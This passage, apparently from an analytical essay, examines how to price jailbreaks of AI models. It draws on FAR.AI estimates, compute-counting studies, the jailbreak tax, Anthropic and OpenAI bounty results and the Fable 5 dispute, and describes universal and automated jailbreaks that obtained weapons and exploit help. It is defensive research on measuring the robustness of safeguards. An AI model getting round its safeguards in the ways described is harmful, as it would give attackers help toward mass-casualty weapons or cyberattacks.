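FAR.AI states in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its dollar figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market". A buyer with the tools to search for a jailbreak would not pay much more than the cost of the search, but a buyer without them might pay many times that. The price would also depend on how long the jailbreak was likely to work. Gleave compared jailbreaks of the strongest models to software flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. An attacker can use one unnoticed for a while, but heavy use exposes it, and developers can retrain their filters quickly. In Schechter and Smith's formula, a higher chance of exposure makes an exploit worth less to a thief. FAR.AI's estimate counts only the cost of the search, so the chance of exposure doesn't affect it.

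The estimate also leaves out the cost of losing an account. Developers ban users who repeatedly trigger the safeguards, but Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that bans are weak because people can easily get new accounts from resellers. He suggested requiring a deposit of, say, $500 before a customer can use the newest model. If an attacker spent $102 of the deposit on a jailbreak and then lost the account and the remaining money, the attack would cost $500, about five times as much, with no change to how the model responds.

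### Attackers can choose the weakest model

Schechter had in mind a customer choosing between two products, such as a bank that becomes harder to rob by buying the stronger one. With AI models, the attacker chooses. Somebody who wants help with a chemical weapon can jailbreak Grok for about $102, however much it costs to jailbreak Claude. Anthropic's safeguards keep Anthropic from being the source of that help, but they do little to protect the victims. FAR.AI concludes that safety depends heavily on the least protected advanced model an attacker can use.

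This holds only if the weaker model's help is good enough. When only one model can solve a particular problem, what matters is the cost of jailbreaking that model. People can also choose models beyond the four on the leaderboard, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. FAR.AI tests the leading open-weight models, and Gleave said it had never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. He expects that misuse would move to those models if every company matched the best safeguards.

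### Counting computation instead of dollars

If a developer halves its charges, the estimated cost of jailbreaking its model halves too, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, avoided this problem by counting the arithmetic operations that an attack uses. They took the idea from classical computer security, where an attack's "work factor" is the computation it requires. Processing a piece of text takes a language model approximately

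operations = 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and L is the length of the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations for 250 tokens. The researchers added up the operations for the model under attack, for any model that helps the attacker, and for the one that judges the answers. They then reported the average number of operations an attack had used per request by the time it had succeeded on half of the requests.

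They tried three kinds of attack on small open-weight models, with up to ten tries per request. The most demanding kind needed 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The least demanding kind needed only 2.8 times as much, rising from 8.2 trillion operations to 22.8 trillion. By Schechter's definition, the larger model therefore costs only 2.8 times as much to break. Extra safety training for another small model, Qwen3-4B, raised the computation needed for the least demanding attack by only 16%.

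More training did not always make a model harder to jailbreak. For Tulu 3, the attack that used the least computation took 52.4 trillion operations after the first stage of post-training, but only 25.7 trillion after the last.

Counting operations makes different kinds of attacks comparable, but a large model uses more operations for each attempt, so part of its higher total comes from running the model. Outsiders can't do the calculation for Claude or GPT because the companies don't publish those models' sizes. When an attack succeeded on fewer than half of the requests within ten tries, Ehghaghi and colleagues reported the failure as an infinite cost, though a more persistent attacker might still succeed.

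### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A cheap jailbreak is worth little if the model's answers are wrong. Researchers call the loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution about two studies of it, which had very different results. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained models to refuse mathematics questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. Mathematics is harmless, and its answers are easy to check. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%. At that rate, an attacker has to ask about 12 times as many questions to get each correct answer, and still has to work out which answers are correct, which is much harder with an unfamiliar chemical procedure than with arithmetic.

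In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, found that jailbreaking newer models caused almost no loss of capability. Gleave thought this was most likely because more capable models can overcome most of the jailbreak tax, and he warned against relying on the tax for safety.

FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. It built the grader's checklists from the answers of another jailbroken model, so a response could score well by repeating that model's mistakes. The $102 for Grok is therefore the cost of getting detailed, relevant answers, some of which may be wrong. If Zhu and colleagues' results also hold for Grok, jailbreaking adds few errors to those Grok would make anyway.

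## Jailbreak bounties: what an offered reward shows and how to design one

Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders for jailbreaks, and their largest rewards go to universal ones. An unclaimed reward can serve as Schechter's lower bound only if people have seriously searched for a jailbreak, so the hours they spent searching matter more than the size of the reward.

### What the bounties found

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. Testers had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps.

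In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

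Later that year Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It invited selected testers, closed the bounty on May 18 and moved the testers to a new one for Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a similar system on the same Sonnet model. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question, after an average of 27 hours each. At $100 an hour, that is $2,700 per jailbreak, but the average leaves out testers who found nothing.

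Anthropic's newer safeguards did better. In 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak and only one "high-risk" flaw, an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions. It took 30 hours to find. The older system had 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The newer safeguards are therefore probably better, but these counts aren't enough to be sure.

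Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty on its cybersecurity safeguards that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* adds that testers made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. The UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to jailbreak the model for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it could get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but not to complete a long attack. The institute warned that these times do not measure how robust the safeguards are, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods.

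OpenAI's bounties focus on biology. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions for its ChatGPT agent, and *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions, or $10,000 for doing so with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. In the announcement, OpenAI did not report how many hours people had spent searching or whether anyone had won the earlier reward.

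Anthropic now takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, but its announcement lists no reward amounts. Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty excludes jailbreaks under its May 2026 rules, which give a separate email address for reporting them.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Shortly after the launch on June 9, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic answered that this was not a true jailbreak, because coaxing a model past its own refusals leaves in place the separate classifiers that block the most dangerous material. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. By contrast, Schneier (2026) wrote in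 *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restriction within days.

Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku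 4.5, and that all of them could produce it. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 11 jailbreaks from the catalogue of the firm 0DIN had worked on Fable 5 before the suspension, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN runs a jailbreak bounty and sells a scanning tool, so it profits when customers worry about known jailbreaks. The counts still suggest that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, although the suspension cut the test short.

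The number of breaks in Fable 5 could therefore be zero, two or eleven, depending on the definition. Anthropic's bounty found no universal jailbreaks and two narrow ones. Hall counted eleven techniques as working but did not define how much harmful help each had to obtain. The government acted on a finding that Anthropic considered routine defensive work. A price for "a jailbreak of Fable 5" is meaningful only if the people quoting it agree on which of these results count as jailbreaks.

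### What 1,000 hours without a success can show

Suppose that every hour of search has the same chance of success, that the hours are independent of one another, and that a universal jailbreak takes m hours on average to find. The chance of finding nothing in T hours is then

e^(−T/m).

This falls to 5% when T is about three times m, the same rule of three that FAR.AI used. If 1,000 hours of searching find nothing, m is at least 334 hours with 95% confidence. At $100 an hour, the average search costs at least about $33,400.

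The calculation does not use the size of the reward. If people had searched for only ten hours, the limit would be about $330, even with $50,000 on offer. The 2024 bounty offered $15,000, but people searched for 3,000 hours, which supports a limit of $100,000 on the same assumptions. An unclaimed reward is useful mainly because it attracts searchers, and someone still has to count their hours to calculate the limit.

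The assumptions are generous, and the February 2025 challenge shows how badly they can fail. Nobody passed in the first five days, which accounted for about 2,640 of the 3,700 hours if people spread their effort evenly over the week. The rule would then have put the average at no less than 880 hours per pass. In the last two days, four entrants passed in about 1,060 hours, or one per 265 hours. Entrants had been learning, so an hour late in the week was more likely to produce a pass, and the prizes may also have attracted more skilled people.

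Hours also don't simply add up across people. One hundred testers who give up after ten hours each supply 1,000 hours, but they may all miss a jailbreak that takes one skilled person 30 hours of continuous work. Cunningham and colleagues report that a universal jailbreak of another version of the safeguards took 100 hours to discover. The $33,000 is best read as what this crowd would expect to spend working in this way. A specialist might spend much less, which would lower the cost to break.

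A claimed reward is also hard to interpret. The public challenge paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour of participants' time. At $100 an hour, that time was worth $370,000, so many participants must have worked for interest or reputation, or overestimated their chances of winning. A criminal would have to pay people who don't have those reasons to accept low pay.

### Whether Schechter's assumptions hold

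Schechter's company repairs each reported flaw and waits until the reports stop. Software flaws can often be removed completely, but an AI developer's fix usually just makes a jailbreak less likely to work. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and the company says that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic later relaxes it to please customers, old jailbreaks may work again. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, Ben Hayum argues that the boundary a model learns between allowed and forbidden requests will always have exploitable errors.

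The best reply is that one repair can stop a whole family of jailbreaks. Anthropic replaced a filter that checked only the user's request with one that also checked the answer as the model wrote it, and the rate of high-risk flaws per attempt fell by more than half. 0DIN's falling counts also support this. Even if reports never stop completely, repairs can therefore raise the cost to break. But a repaired model is a new product, so evidence about the old one only partly applies to it.

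Comparing a jailbreak's cost with the money it could earn makes sense for people who could profit from cyberattacks, whom Anthropic expected to try to circumvent Fable 5's safeguards. The comparison is a poor guide to states or terrorist groups that want mass casualties, because they would not stop just because a jailbreak costs more than it would earn. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

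Attackers who aren't after money still have budgets and limited time. A search that costs $33,000 would stop a group with $5,000 but would hardly stop a government. The cost to break remains a fair measure of strength whatever the attacker wants, because the work is the same. But Schechter's rule for judging whether that strength is enough doesn't work here, because it compares the cost with the value of the loot, and there is no loot. The reward also won't tempt a committed attacker to report a jailbreak, so the company has to hope that an honest tester finds the same one.

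Schechter also wanted anyone to be able to claim the reward, anonymously if necessary. But OpenAI requires an application, an existing ChatGPT account and a signed confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's $25,000 bounty was open only to people it invited. Outside such bounties, a tester who keeps triggering the safeguards risks losing their account. These rules reduce the number of testers, and they may keep out the unconventional people who are good at this work.

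The companies have reasons for the rules. A published jailbreak for biological weapons could do harm before anyone fixes it, and Anthropic said that a small group let it give testers quick feedback. Testers in the public challenge also had two advantages that a criminal lacks. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the safeguards unchanged all week. Selecting testers can also raise the group's average skill. Even so, the unclaimed reward was misleading for one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty then found several, using automated tools and substantial effort.

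Automation can also make a price obsolete within weeks. Hayum describes a method, developed by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, that made jailbreaks much easier to discover. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. At $100 an hour, that is $600, not counting the cost of developing its methods. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the same model. The gap does not prove that the reward was too high, because the tasks may have differed, but it shows that a company's offer can be far from what a well-equipped team spends.

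Defenders can run automated searches too. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of its tests against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. A developer can repeat such a test cheaply after every change, while a human bounty takes weeks. But the test tracks whether known kinds of attack are getting harder, whereas a bounty gives people a reason to invent new ones.

### A bounty that measures robustness

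Existing bounties already have much of what a better one would need, especially a well-developed definition of a break. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI required one prompt that answers all five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Cunningham and colleagues required each answer to score at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A bounty meant to measure the cost of a jailbreak should publish a rule like these before testing starts and count partial successes, which would address Willison's objection. It should also state how long an attack the jailbreak must work through, because the UK institute's results on Fable 5 show that success on single questions does not guarantee success on a long attack.

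Rewards should then depend on severity. OpenAI did this roughly in 2025 with its $25,000 and $10,000 prizes, and it leaves smaller awards to its own discretion. Anthropic has published a draft of a finer scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
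- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the known technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise, for instance when no quick repair exists, but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would also score at or near zero, if Anthropic's tests of the other models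 are right. The scale thus favours the company's side of the June dispute, which is one reason to let somebody else apply it.

Anthropic designed its severity scale to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, so a bounty can't simply attach prices to the scale's levels. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability, which lowers its severity. Yet this is the jailbreak whose price would show that the model is hard to break. A bounty meant to measure that difficulty should sort jailbreaks by capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, and let the price show how hard they are to find. Each class needs its own reward, so that a report of a minor jailbreak does not reset the price of a universal one.

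No company yet raises the reward on a schedule, as Schechter proposed. Anthropic's top offer went from $15,000 to $25,000 and OpenAI's from $25,000 to $50,000, but each increase was a single decision. Anthropic was also testing different safeguards by then, whereas OpenAI's higher reward covered both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. A company could instead tie increases to search effort. If it started at $10,000 and added $10,000 after every 300 hours without a valid claim, the reward would be $50,000 from hour 1,200 to hour 1,500. If nobody had claimed it by hour 1,500, the rule of three would also give an average search cost of at least $50,000 at $100 an hour, so the reward would rise in step with the evidence for it. If too few people volunteer, the company can pay some testers by the hour. At the same rate, 1,500 hours would cost $150,000, three times the $50,000 reward, which the company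 keeps if nobody claims it. This helps explain why companies can advertise more cheaply with an unclaimed prize than with a proper search.

Anthropic publishes hours, attempts and sometimes the number of participants. It should also publish how the hours were distributed, how experienced the testers were and how much they spent on computing. The number of testers should stay secret until the round ends, as in Ozment's auction.

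The company offering the bounty still usually judges the submissions. HackerOne hosted the 2025 challenge, but Anthropic decided which winning jailbreaks were universal, and its automated grader returned refusals instead of grades for about 10% of the submissions for one question. Hayum proposes that two US bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reported jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other developers' models and assess their severity. That would give the bounty something like Ozment's trusted third party for serious cases. This arrangement would not be fully neutral, since the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5. A panel with members from several countries' institutes would be harder for one government or company to sway.

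Every published price should come with a model version and a date, and each significant update should start a new round. OpenAI partly does this by moving its bounty to the newest model. Updates to an existing model's safeguards matter as much as new models. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that about 85% fewer requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but that kind of check does not measure what it would cost a determined attacker to find a jailbreak. Anthropic had already changed the cyber classifier at the end of June, so the 1,000 hours of testing before the launch were done on safeguards that customers no longer use.
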